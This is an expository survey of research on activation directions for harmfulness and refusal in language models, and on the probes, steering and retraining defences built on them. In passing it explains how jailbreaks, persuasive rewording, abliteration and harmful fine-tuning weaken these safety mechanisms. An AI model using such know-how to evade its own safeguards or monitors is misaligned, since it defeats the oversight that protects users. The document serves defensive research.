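# Measuring the overlap between harmful and benign activation directions in language models

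## Activation directions and the defences that use them

An activation direction is a direction in the space of a language model's internal numbers, or activations, that researchers take to represent a property such as whether a request is harmful or whether the model is about to refuse it. Some safety defences read these directions to detect harmful requests, some shift the model's activations along them while it runs, and others retrain the model to change its internal geometry. Harmless requests are represented in the same space, so a defence that uses a badly chosen direction may burden ordinary users, miss attackers, or both. Researchers measure the overlap between harmful and benign directions partly because they hope to predict such failures.

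Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models (those anyone can download) with roughly 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. These models are small compared with the commercial systems of 2026, so results from them may not carry over to those systems.

### From text to vectors

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of (typically) a few thousand numbers. It then passes these vectors through a few dozen layers. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write what layer $l$ does at token position $t$ as

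$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^l(x_t)$$

The attention term, $\mathrm{Attn}$, brings in information from the tokens up to and including this one. The second term is a small neural network (a multilayer perceptron) that processes each position separately. The vector $h$ is the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and position is an activation. Since each layer adds to the stream, what an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. An activation measured halfway through the model can therefore carry information about an answer the model has not begun to write, and changing that activation can alter the answer.

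The token position where activations are measured matters as much as the layer. An activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so an activation early in a prompt cannot reflect how the prompt ends. Chat models wrap the user's words in a template of marker tokens, so two natural places to measure are the end of the user's words and the end of the template. Zhao and colleagues found that activations at the end of the user's words group mainly by whether the prompt is harmful, while those at the end of the template group mainly by whether the model refuses. A harmfulness direction and a refusal direction therefore need not be the same.

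### How a direction can stand for a property

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of thousands, so that every prompt were a point on a graph. Harmful prompts cluster around (4, 4) and harmless ones around (1, 0). The arrow from the harmless centre to the harmful centre is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction as a unit vector, (0.6, 0.8). A new prompt's score is 0.6 times its first number plus 0.8 times its second. The harmful centre scores 5.6 and the harmless centre 0.6, so the midpoint is 3.1. A prompt at (3, 3) scores 4.2, which is above the midpoint, so it is classed as harmful.

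Now let the harmless prompts spread widely along the horizontal axis, say because that number also tracks how technical a prompt is. A harmless but very technical prompt at (6, 0) scores 3.6, and it lands on the harmful side too. The direction has a horizontal component and this prompt has a great deal of horizontal in it, which is all that went wrong. The cosine between (0.6, 0.8) and the horizontal axis is 0.6, an angle of about 53 degrees. This is overlap between a harmful and a benign direction in its simplest form. (Between whole subspaces, meaning all the combinations of several directions, a single angle no longer suffices and the comparison needs principal angles.)

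With real activations the recipe is the same. Take a set $H$ of harmful prompts and a set $B$ of benign ones, average the activations of each at a fixed layer and position, subtract, and scale to length one:

$$v = \frac{\mu_H - \mu_B}{\lVert \mu_H - \mu_B \rVert}, \qquad \mu_S = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{p \in S} h_t^{l}(p)$$

The meaning of a difference-in-means direction depends entirely on the two sets of prompts it contrasts. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, describe the version that contrasts harmful with harmless prompts. Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, instead contrast prompts that the model refuses with prompts that it answers. Both groups call the result a refusal direction. The two contrasts would be the same for a model that refused every harmful prompt and no others, but real models answer some harmful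 prompts and refuse some harmless ones.

A direction that separates two clusters of activations may have no effect on the model's behaviour. Calling the direction causal is a stronger claim, that changing the activation along it changes the behaviour in the predicted way. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made this claim prominent in safety research with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each of 13 open-source chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, they found one direction that mediated refusal. Intervening on it could make a model refuse harmless requests or fail to refuse harmful ones. Refusal, which developers put much effort into training, seemed to depend on a single number per activation, its component along that direction.

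Later work has complicated that picture without overturning it. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that all mediate refusal in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* points to a tension between a single-direction mechanism and the many reasons models refuse and styles they refuse in. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) separates a component tied to harmful requests from one tied to requests about the model itself. The cosine between the two components is 0.25, an angle of about 75 degrees. A difference-in-means direction, computed following Arditi and colleagues, has a cosine of 0.68 with the harmful-request component and 0.24 with the self-reference component. These values fit a blend better than a single pure feature.

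### Detectors, steering and retraining

All the defences below have to cope with adversarial inputs, which are inputs designed to make a model or its defence fail. An adversarial input designed to get a harmful answer out of a chat model is usually called a jailbreak.

Detectors read a model's activations without changing them. A linear detector, or probe, computes a score much like the one on the graph paper, $s = w \cdot h + b$, and raises a flag when $s$ passes a threshold. Training chooses the weights $w$, so they need not match the difference in means. Probes add almost no computation because the model already computes its activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes for requests to carry out cyberattacks, work that informed the probes Google DeepMind now runs on user-facing versions of Gemini. This domain is hard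 because an attacker's request can look very much like a defender's, and somewhat like ordinary programming. Their probes did about as well as a language model used as a classifier, which takes much more computation. They also report that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks, which an attacker tunes to the defence in place.

The common yardstick for a detector is AUROC, the probability that it scores a random harmful example above a random benign one:

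$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{harmful}}) > s(x_{\text{benign}})\big)$$

AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. It involves no threshold, which makes detectors easy to compare, but it does not show what users will experience. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a detector that flags 1% of harmless requests raises about 100 false alarms for every harmful request. Developers of deployed systems therefore track how often those systems flag real traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents an Anthropic system in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a heavier second stage. In a trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges, against 0.38% for the previous generation. In more than 1,700 hours of paid attempts to break it, nobody found a single strategy that drew fully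 detailed answers to all eight target questions. These results are for the whole system, whose second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier model, so they cannot be credited to the probe's direction alone.

Steering changes activations while the model runs. In its plainest defensive form, which Sheng and colleagues write out, it adds a multiple of a refusal direction $r$ at chosen layers:

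$$h' = h + \lambda r$$

The strength $\lambda$ sets how hard the push is. Every prompt gets the same push, including harmless ones, which predictably leads to over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues give the example of someone asking how to kill the lights in a room. Test sets such as XSTest collect harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Sheng and colleagues sort existing fixes into those that refine the vector and those that apply it only when an activation looks malicious. Their method, AlphaSteer, replaces the fixed vector with a learned matrix that maps benign activations to nearly zero and malicious ones to roughly $r$.

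Steering can also target directions other than refusal. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) compute a direction from other characters a model can play towards its default assistant persona. They clamp activations only when these leave their normal range along that direction. They report fewer harmful or bizarre responses and no loss of capability on three open models of 27 to 70 billion parameters, which are larger than most in this literature.

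Retraining changes the weights, so the model itself produces different activations. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known example, the circuit breaker. On examples of harmful output, training pushes the model's representations until they are at right angles to those of the original model. On ordinary conversations, it penalises any movement away from the original. This is meant to leave the model with no usable harmful state even if an attack gets past refusal. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average attack success rate, the share of adversarial inputs that obtain a harmful response, fell from 38.1% to 3.8% across the paper's test conditions, which were mostly attacks that the training had not covered. The score on MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, barely changed (8.05 to 8.00).

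A defence's measured attack success rate depends on the attacks used to test it. Schwinn (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, re-evaluated circuit breakers under stronger attacks and concluded that their robustness claims may be overestimated. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) studies a later training defence and derives a direction from it by averaging the difference between the retrained model's activations and the original's. Adding that direction to the original Qwen3-8B made it refuse jailbreaks. Refusals of harmless prompts stayed near zero at moderate strengths and reached about 21% at the strongest. The angle between this direction and any benign one was the same at every strength, so the angle alone cannot show how many harmless prompts the model will refuse.

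### The hypothesis

Two hypotheses link the geometry to how well these defences work. First, if a defence's direction overlaps with benign directions, the defence should harm benign use. A detector should raise false alarms, as it did for the technical prompt at (6, 0), and steering should disturb harmless tasks. Second, if a defence's direction does not overlap with the directions that cause harmful behaviour, attackers should be able to find inputs that change what the defence responds to without changing the harmful behaviour. On the graph paper, suppose that harmful answers depended only on the vertical number. A prompt at (−1, 4) would then be as dangerous as one at (4, 4), but it would score 2.6 and pass as harmless.

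A good defence direction would lie close to the directions that cause harmful behaviour and overlap little with activations from ordinary prompts. Whether such a direction exists is an empirical question. If those causal directions lie within the benign subspace, which is spanned by the directions that carry most of the variation among harmless prompts, no direction can meet both requirements.

Both parts are contested. In favour of the first, AlphaSteer is designed on the assumption that leaving benign activations unchanged will preserve benign behaviour, and its test results largely support this. A low-overlap defence also seems possible. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that the angle between a harm direction and the leading component of benign variation averages about 82 degrees across 12 models. That is close to a right angle,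 although the leading component is only one of many in the benign subspace.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) present the most direct challenge in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They steered three open models of 4 to 12 billion parameters towards around 50 behaviours each and scored the effect on 67. Cosine similarity between steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of five alternative similarity measures reached 23%. One reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, but side effects may not be. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Similarity to the refusal direction, a common safety check, showed no positive correlation with the measured effect on refusal. Ong and colleagues compared single behaviours with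 one another, so their result is stronger evidence against using the cosine between two steering vectors than against measures of overlap with a benign subspace in general. Wollschläger and colleagues add that two directions can be orthogonal where they are measured and still interfere under intervention, because the later layers are not linear.

For the second part, *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) gives reason to worry that an accurate probe may not be reading anything the model uses, because a probe can put large weight on directions that have no causal effect. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks produce the predicted separation, lowering the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high, but that persuasive rewording sometimes lowers the harmfulness signal as well. An attacker also usually chooses words and cannot set activations directly, and a given point in activation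 space may not correspond to any prompt someone could write.

Some defences already use geometry as a stand-in for robustness. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) trains a steering defence on simulated jailbreak activations and checks how well these cover the subspaces that real attacks occupy, because steering is expected to be weak wherever coverage is missing. The paper treats coverage as an interpretive proxy and states that it is not a formal causal proof.

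## Extracting harmful and benign directions

An overlap score depends on how each of the two directions was extracted, which involves choosing the prompts to contrast, the token position and layer at which to read activations, the formula that turns activations into a vector, and the number of vectors to keep. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, by Isaac Llorente-Saguer, varies several of these choices on the same 12 models. The models span four families (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3), each in three versions: the base model, the instruction-tuned model, and an "abliterated" model with the refusal direction edited out of its weights. They have 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, which is small even for this literature, though a further test on Qwen3.5 goes up to 9 billion.

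### Prompt sets and their confounds

A difference in means picks up everything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts. Suppose that some irrelevant feature, such as a final full stop, adds a fixed vector $f$ to the activation, and that a share $p_H$ of the harmful prompts and a share $p_B$ of the benign prompts have it. Then

$$\mu_H - \mu_B = d + (p_H - p_B)\, f$$

where $d$ is the part due to harmfulness. The unwanted term disappears only if the feature is equally common in both sets.

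All the prompts that Llorente-Saguer used from AdvBench, a collection of 520 direct harmful instructions, end in a full stop. In Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions that many of these studies use as their benign set, only about 0.1% of prompts have final punctuation. The difference in frequency, $p_H - p_B$, is therefore almost 1, and a classifier that used only the last punctuation mark reached an AUROC above 0.99. A direction fitted to the raw prompts could have separated the two sets almost perfectly without having anything to do with harm. Llorente-Saguer stripped the final punctuation from every prompt before taking any measurements.

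Testing on prompts from a different source can expose this kind of fault. The prompts in HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two other collections of harmful requests, had no final punctuation to strip, so a full-stop direction would have scored them like Alpaca prompts. Llorente-Saguer fitted each direction on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts and kept the other collections for testing. Against Alpaca, the AUROC averaged 0.992 on unused AdvBench prompts, 0.961 on HarmBench and 0.962 on JailbreakBench, so most of what the directions detect is not specific to AdvBench. They also do not simply detect odd text, since a score based on how improbable each prompt is under the model reached an AUROC of only 0.52 to 0.67.

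Topic is harder to balance, because harmful requests tend to cover different subjects from everyday ones. Zhao and colleagues extracted a separate harmfulness direction for each of several categories of harm. In Qwen2-7B, the direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of only 0.6 with those for the other categories. A prompt set that over-represents one category will give a direction that partly represents that category's subject matter.

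Researchers usually check whether a direction tracks topic and vocabulary rather than harm by testing it on harmless prompts that look harmful. XSTest includes a question about how to "strangle" options, which is a trading strategy. ShieldGemma, a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters, caught 80% to 95% of harmful prompts when its threshold let it flag 1% of Alpaca prompts, but only 15% to 31% when the threshold was set on XSTest instead. Llorente-Saguer's direction separated all three harmful collections from XSTest slightly better than from Alpaca. This is odd, because look-alikes should be harder to separate from harmful prompts. Many XSTest prompts are questions while the harmful prompts are mostly commands, so sentence form may be helping the detector. A fairer set of look-alikes would match the harmful prompts in form as well as vocabulary.

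Blunt wording is another likely confound, because the prompts in collections such as AdvBench state their harmful aim outright. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that compares an activation with the average harmful and average harmless activations. In tests on jailbreaks that had worked on three models, it caught 91% to 100% of those that used adversarial suffixes, but only 42% to 75% of those that reworded the request persuasively. A harmfulness direction that partly tracked bluntness would produce this gap. But persuasive rewording is difficult for other detectors too. Llama Guard 3, a model trained specifically to flag unsafe text, caught at most 18% of the same prompts.

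Harmfulness is also confounded with refusal, since chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones. One remedy is to hold harmfulness constant, as *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) does. It computes the refusal direction from harmful requests alone, contrasting those the model refused with those it carried out. When a model refuses nearly all harmful requests, too few carried-out requests remain for this comparison, and the paper reports no direction.

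They mainly studied prompt format, posing the same harmful requests as ordinary chat and as tasks for a model with access to software tools. They tested eight models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, and the refusal rate was 16 to 84 percentage points lower in the tool format. In Llama-3.1-8B it dropped from 94% to 10%, and showing the model the tools while still asking for a conversational reply lowered it to 40%. Information about harm was easy to decode in both formats. A direction extracted from chat prompts may therefore separate harmful from harmless tasks in an agent but have the wrong threshold for predicting refusal.

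Where prompts come in several formats, Rodríguez and colleagues subtract each format's own average before they compare harmful with benign:

$$\tilde{x}^{(c)} = x^{(c)} - \mu^{(c)}_{\text{all}}$$

Here $c$ is the format and $\mu^{(c)}_{\text{all}}$ is the mean over all prompts in that format. If format adds a constant vector, the subtraction removes it. But each format must contain both harmful and benign prompts. If every harmful prompt were a tool task and every benign prompt were chat, subtracting the averages would remove the harm signal along with the format. Rodríguez and colleagues also exclude each request, in all its formats, from the data used to fit the direction that scores it.

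### Token position and pooling

Most studies read activations at a single token, either the last token of the user's message or the last token of the chat template, which comes a few tokens later, just before the model's answer.

Zhao and colleagues first showed that those closing tokens matter by leaving them out. The refusal rate on harmful AdvBench prompts fell in all three models they tested:

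| Model | Refusals with closing tokens | Refusals without |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B chat | 100% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3-8B instruct | 96% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2-7B instruct | 98% | 81.3% |

To find out what each position represents, they needed prompts on which harmfulness and refusal come apart. They averaged the activations of harmful prompts that the model refused, and of harmless prompts that it answered, and then scored any other activation $h$ by which average it resembled more:

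$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

The informative cases are harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the user's words, the answered harmful prompts mostly scored above zero and the refused harmless ones mostly scored below it. At the end of the template, the signs were reversed. In Llama 2, the harmfulness direction extracted at the end of the user's words and the refusal direction extracted at the end of the template had an average cosine of about 0.1, an angle of roughly 84 degrees.

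Steering alone could not distinguish the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, because adding either one to harmless prompts in Llama 3 produced refusals, up to 94% of the time for the harmfulness direction and up to 100% for the refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues therefore devised a reply-inversion test, in which they appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The correct answer was the agreeable "Certainly" for a harmful prompt and "No" for a harmless one. Pushing a harmless prompt along a direction should turn "No" into "Certainly" if the direction changes the model's assessment of harm, but should leave the answer as "No" if it only makes the model more inclined to refuse.

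The two directions behaved differently. On harmless prompts, the harmfulness direction moved answers towards "Certainly", while the refusal direction generally left them at "No". On harmful prompts, subtracting the harmfulness direction produced "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. This is good evidence that the two directions have different functions, because a single shared direction could not have both effects. It is weaker evidence about what "harmfulness" is inside the model. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that a harmfulness signal may not always be enough to trigger a refusal.

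Llorente-Saguer's main method, max-pooling, uses all the tokens in a prompt instead of picking one. For each dimension of the activation, it keeps the highest value across the tokens. This does not depend on where the harmful part appears in the prompt, and it needs no chat template, so it works on base models. The drawback is that the resulting vector mixes values from different tokens, so the model never computes it at any single position. A direction found this way can be used in a detector that pools the same way, but there is less reason to expect it to work for steering.

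The method used to combine or select token activations has a large effect on the extracted direction. In the four instruction-tuned models, Llorente-Saguer compared a max-pooled direction with one taken from the last template token, using the same prompts, chat format and layer. The angle between them averaged about 73 degrees. Both directions detected harm almost perfectly on activations extracted by their own method, with average AUROCs of 0.990 and 0.991. On activations extracted by the other method, the AUROC was 0.983 for the max-pooled direction and 0.940 for the last-token direction.

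This comparison set an optimised direction against a plain difference in means, so part of the angle might come from the different formulas. A second experiment, which used differences in means for both directions, largely rules that out. Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction from the max-pooled chat activations and found that the difference in means kept 89% to 98% of its length. The share of length left after removing a direction is the sine of the angle to it, so the two directions lie about 63 to 79 degrees apart. At 63 degrees the cosine is about 0.46, a substantial overlap. Refitting after the removal changed the AUROC by at most 0.02, so detection hardly depended on the shared part.

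Neither direction is a better candidate for the harm direction of these models. The angle between a harmful and a benign direction is interpretable only if both come from the same layer and the same position or pooling method. For detection, the last token of a chat-formatted prompt worked best in these four models, catching 91% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. At the same rate, max-pooling the raw prompts caught 81%, and the last token of the raw prompts caught 69%.

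### Layer

Researchers usually choose a layer by fitting a direction at every layer and keeping the one that does best on held-out prompts. Llorente-Saguer did this with 50 harmful and 50 benign prompts. The choice made little difference in three of the four model families, where the AUROC stayed above 0.92 from the early layers onwards. In Qwen2.5, however, the AUROC of the projection-based directions fell below 0.80 between layers 2 and 20 of 24 and recovered only near the end. A study that used only the middle layer of each model would have concluded that Qwen2.5 represents harm poorly. The best layer can also change during training. In Qwen3.5, it was layer 10 in the base model and layer 22 in the instruction-tuned one.

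The best layer for detection may not be the best for changing behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues steered Llama 3, the harmfulness direction had its largest effect at layer 9 and the refusal direction at layer 11. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction worked best around layer 13. For a steering defence, it is therefore better to select the layer by its effect on answers, using different prompts from those in the final test.

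Depth also affects the relation between harmfulness and refusal. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tracked a "recognition" axis and an "execution" axis through the layers of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The two axes pointed in nearly opposite directions in the early layers, with a cosine of about −0.9, but in the deep layers their cosine approached that of random pairs of vectors. They interpret this as an early reflex that gives way to two separate signals, so that a model can recognise harm without refusing.

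The way they constructed the axes makes the early figure hard to interpret. Wu and colleagues measured activations both normally and with refusal-related attention heads (components of the attention term) switched off. Call the harmful-minus-benign difference $c$ in the normal state and $a$ in the switched-off state. The recognition axis follows $a$, and the execution axis approximately follows $c - a$. Since $a$ enters the two with opposite signs, a negative cosine is partly built in. If $a$ and $c$ were unrelated and equally long, the cosine would already be

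$$\cos(a,\, c-a) = \frac{-\lVert a\rVert^2}{\lVert a\rVert \cdot \sqrt{2}\,\lVert a\rVert} \approx -0.71$$

The actual axes are the weights of trained classifiers, so the match is not exact. The deep-layer result does not have this problem, because the built-in effect would push the cosine below zero rather than towards it. The result also agrees with the low cosine that Zhao and colleagues found with a simpler method. But a badly estimated direction would also give a cosine near zero, so this result does not establish that the two signals are independent.

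### Estimator

The difference in means is the simplest estimator and needs few examples. In Llorente-Saguer's tests it stopped improving at about 50 prompts per class. Its weakness is that it ignores how widely each set of prompts spreads. The standard correction, Fisher's linear discriminant, divides by that spread:

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_H - \mu_B)$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each class. In the two-number example from the introduction, the centres differ by (3, 4) and the harmless prompts spread widely along the horizontal axis. If we take the variance to be 9 horizontally and 1 vertically, Fisher's direction is about (0.08, 1.00) instead of (0.6, 0.8). The harmless technical prompt at (6, 0) now scores 0.5, well below the new midpoint of 2.2, so it no longer causes a false alarm. The direction's angle to the horizontal axis grows from 53 to about 85 degrees, although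 the prompts have not changed.

With real activations, the covariance of a thousand or more numbers cannot be estimated reliably from 200 prompts, so researchers usually stay with the difference in means or train a classifier. Llorente-Saguer's alternative is to search for the direction that ranks the most harmful-benign pairs correctly, using a smooth version of the AUROC:

$$\hat{U}(w) = \frac{1}{n_H n_B}\sum_{i \in H}\sum_{j \in B} \sigma\big(w \cdot (x_i - x_j)\big)$$

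The function $\sigma$ is the logistic sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so each pair contributes more the further the harmful prompt scores above the benign one. This method starts from the difference in means. With 100 examples per class, it gave an average AUROC of 0.982 across the 12 models and caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless ones. The difference in means alone reached 0.975 and caught 70.6%. The paper's list of contributions gives 0.982 as the result for the difference in means, but its results give it as the figure for the optimised direction.

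The two directions differed by only 0.007 in AUROC but by nine percentage points in the share of harmful prompts caught. AUROC averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, whereas a strict threshold depends on the few harmless prompts with the highest scores. Even the better direction missed a fifth of harmful prompts, at a false-alarm rate that would be too high for a busy service. On the same prompts, Llama Guard 3 caught 93% of the harmful ones and WildGuard caught 99.6%. Both are classifiers trained for the task, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and they need a separate pass over the text, while a probe adds about 4 milliseconds.

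The optimised direction and the difference in means lay 9 degrees apart on average, and up to 25 degrees apart in some models. Changing the estimator could therefore shift a reported angle to a benign direction by a similar amount. Detection can also be good at much larger angles. Llorente-Saguer tried a third method, which scores a prompt by its angle to a reference direction instead of its projection onto a direction. The reference direction lay 73 degrees from the difference in means, but the method still achieved an AUROC of 0.962. Its AUROC stayed above 0.95 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5, where projection failed.

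A random direction is a useful control because it can score well above chance. Llorente-Saguer drew one for each model, chose the better of its two signs, and got AUROCs between 0.54 and 0.74. A new method that reaches 0.70 may therefore not have found a direction specific to harmfulness.

### Benign directions and changes between model versions

Benign prompts often have no second class to contrast with, so researchers look for the directions along which the activations vary most. The leading principal component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to all earlier ones. Llorente-Saguer computed the leading component from the 100 Alpaca prompts used for fitting. The introduction's figure of about 82 degrees for the angle between this component and the difference in means is an average across models,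 whose angles ranged from 76 to 87 degrees.

A random vector lay 88.1 degrees from the difference in means in the same models. The harm direction therefore lies somewhat closer to the main benign component than a random direction would. The benign component also depends on the prompts used to compute it. Alpaca consists of short general instructions, and a set with many programming or medical questions could have a different leading component. For a defence, the appropriate benign set is the traffic it will handle.

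Further training can move the directions after someone has extracted them. Llorente-Saguer fitted a difference in means on each base model, at that model's best layer, and applied it unchanged to the instruction-tuned version:

| Family | Rotation from base to instruction-tuned | AUROC, base direction (own direction) | Caught at 1% false positives, base direction (own direction) |
|---|---|---|---|
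| Qwen2.5 | 18° | 0.973 (0.975) | 60% (64%) |
| Qwen3.5 | 17° | 0.988 (0.987) | 82% (82%) |
| Llama-3.2 | 39° | 0.978 (0.988) | 75% (83%) |
| Gemma-3 | 73° | 0.922 (0.979) | 18% (75%) |

In Gemma-3, the old direction still ranked most pairs correctly, but at a strict threshold it missed more than four-fifths of harmful prompts. A newly fitted direction worked well, which indicates that the model's representation of harm was intact but no longer aligned with the old direction. It is unclear why Gemma-3 differs, and a single model family at about 1 billion parameters is weak evidence for a general rule. Still, developers who retrain a model should refit the probe and should not rely on AUROC to show whether the old one still works.

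Other changes to a model affected detection less. The optimised direction's AUROC differed by at most 0.007 between the instruction-tuned and abliterated versions in the per-model results (within 0.003 according to the abstract), so removing the refusal direction from the weights left the signal that a detector needs. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers. The models began to comply with other harmful requests, but their harmfulness scores at the end of the user's words hardly changed.

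### One direction or several

A single vector may be too simple for something as varied as harm. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained 55 linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one for each subcategory of harm, such as employment scams or weapons. They stacked the 55 weight vectors into a matrix and computed its singular values $\sigma_k$, which measure how much of the vectors' combined length falls along each of a series of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is the smallest number $K$ of those directions that accounts for a chosen share $\tau$ of the total:

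$$\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2 \;\geq\; \tau\,\big(\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_{55}^2\big)$$

With $\tau = 0.95$, the effective rank was 1 in every layer except the second to last. If the probes have similar lengths, a typical probe in those rank-1 layers lies within about 13 degrees of one dominant direction. Taken at face value, this result means that the 55 kinds of harm share almost a single direction.

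The results of Shah and colleagues call for caution because the dominant direction may well separate Alpaca-like text from other text more than harmful text from harmless text. They used ten harmful prompts per subcategory and ten Alpaca prompts, apparently the same ten each time, and a shared benign set can by itself make the directions similar. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on held-out data of the same kind but only 65% on new data, which consisted of HarmBench prompts and school mathematics problems. Nine of the ten words with the highest probe scores for weapons at layer 16 were also among the top ten for data theft at layer 19, including "the", "Halifax" and "spokesman". A separate limitation is that the probes read the output of the attention term and not the residual stream.

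Zhao and colleagues used the same collection of categorised harmful questions but reached a different conclusion. Their average cosine of 0.6 for the hate, harassment and violence direction is too low for the directions to lie close to a single line. If 55 vectors of equal length all had cosines of 0.6 with one another, the dominant direction would account for about 61% of the total, well short of 95%. Their refusal directions were more alike, with an average cosine of 0.89 for the same category. Zhao and colleagues took differences in means at the end of the user's words in Qwen2-7B, whereas Shah and colleagues trained probes on every token, mainly in Llama. On Qwen2-7B, Shah and colleagues also reached rank 1 only at lower values of $\tau$. Whether harm has one direction or many appears to depend partly on the extraction method.

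Another way to count dimensions is to remove a direction and refit, and here too the results seem to conflict. Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction, trained new probes on what remained, and again found high accuracy. When Llorente-Saguer removed the difference in means, the refitted AUROC fell on average to 0.598 with max-pooled activations and 0.780 with last-token activations. Llorente-Saguer concludes that the signal is concentrated along one direction. But removing the difference in means gives the harmful and benign fitting prompts the same average activation, so any linear score computed on what remains has the same mean for both classes. Little separation could have survived, however many dimensions the signal has. Removing a trained probe's direction does not equalise the averages, which probably explains why Shah and colleagues' new probes were still accurate.

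Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, argue for several directions based on what safety training changes. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse jailbreaks, then fitted a linear map, $x \mapsto Wx + b$, from each activation before training to its value afterwards. The matrix $W - I$ describes the change, and its main directions are those that training altered most. One dominant direction predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller ones responded to features of the prompt such as hypothetical framing and role-play.

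Pan and colleagues used the same effective-rank formula, but on this matrix of changes. With ordinary supervised fine-tuning the rank stayed at 1 through the first ten layers, peaked around layer 20 and returned to 1 at the last layer. With a method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, it was still rising at the end. These ranks cannot be set against the one from the 55 probes, because a feature the model had before safety training contributes nothing to $W - I$, however important it is. (Refusal cones rest on different evidence again, namely interventions.)

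They also found that the best of the first 100 components in each layer predicted refusal about as well as a conventional probe, although none had much cosine similarity with it. Picking the best of 100 inflates the result, but the finding is consistent with their suggestion that a single probe direction blends several features. The minor components may matter as much as the dominant one for measuring overlap with benign use, since fiction and role-play are ordinary requests to a chat model. An overlap score computed from the dominant direction alone would omit the minor components.

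## Computing angles and overlap scores

Extraction yields one or more harmful directions and, usually, a larger number of benign ones. The right comparison depends on how many directions are on each side. A cosine is enough to compare two single directions, but comparing a direction with a subspace requires a projection, and comparing two subspaces requires a list of principal angles. Most studies then reduce those angles to one score.

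### One direction against another

For two directions $u$ and $v$, the usual measure is the signed cosine:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The sign of the cosine matters when both directions have a meaningful orientation. A difference-in-means direction points from benign to harmful, so adding a steering vector to the activations raises the harmfulness score if the vector's cosine with that direction is positive and lowers it if the cosine is negative. For a principal component, software may return either the component or its negative, so only the absolute value of the cosine is meaningful.

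Cosine similarity does not depend on the lengths of the vectors being compared. Two sets of prompts whose average activations barely differ still give a unit vector, and nothing in that vector distinguishes it from one computed from two sets that are far apart.

### One direction against a subspace

Let the columns of $Q_B$ be perpendicular unit vectors $b_1, \dots, b_k$ that span a benign subspace $B$. The share of a unit vector $v$'s squared length that lies inside $B$ is

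$$s(v,B) = \lVert Q_B^\top v\rVert^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (b_i \cdot v)^2 = \cos^2\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $v$ and the nearest direction in $B$. Shares add up over perpendicular directions, which is why an angle to the leading benign component says so little. The figure of about 82 degrees from the 12 small models corresponds to a share of only 2%. But if 50 components each lay 82 degrees from the harm direction, together they would contain 97% of its squared length.

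The share does not show which components of $B$ the harmful direction overlaps with. It would be 30% whether 30% of the direction's squared length lay along the strongest benign component or along the fortieth, which is barely active on ordinary prompts.

### Centring

A benign subspace usually comes from a matrix of activations, one for each prompt. Its leading singular vectors are the directions that hold most of the matrix's energy, meaning the sum of its squared entries. For $n$ activations $h_i$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$,

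$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i h_i^\top = \Sigma + \mu\mu^\top$$
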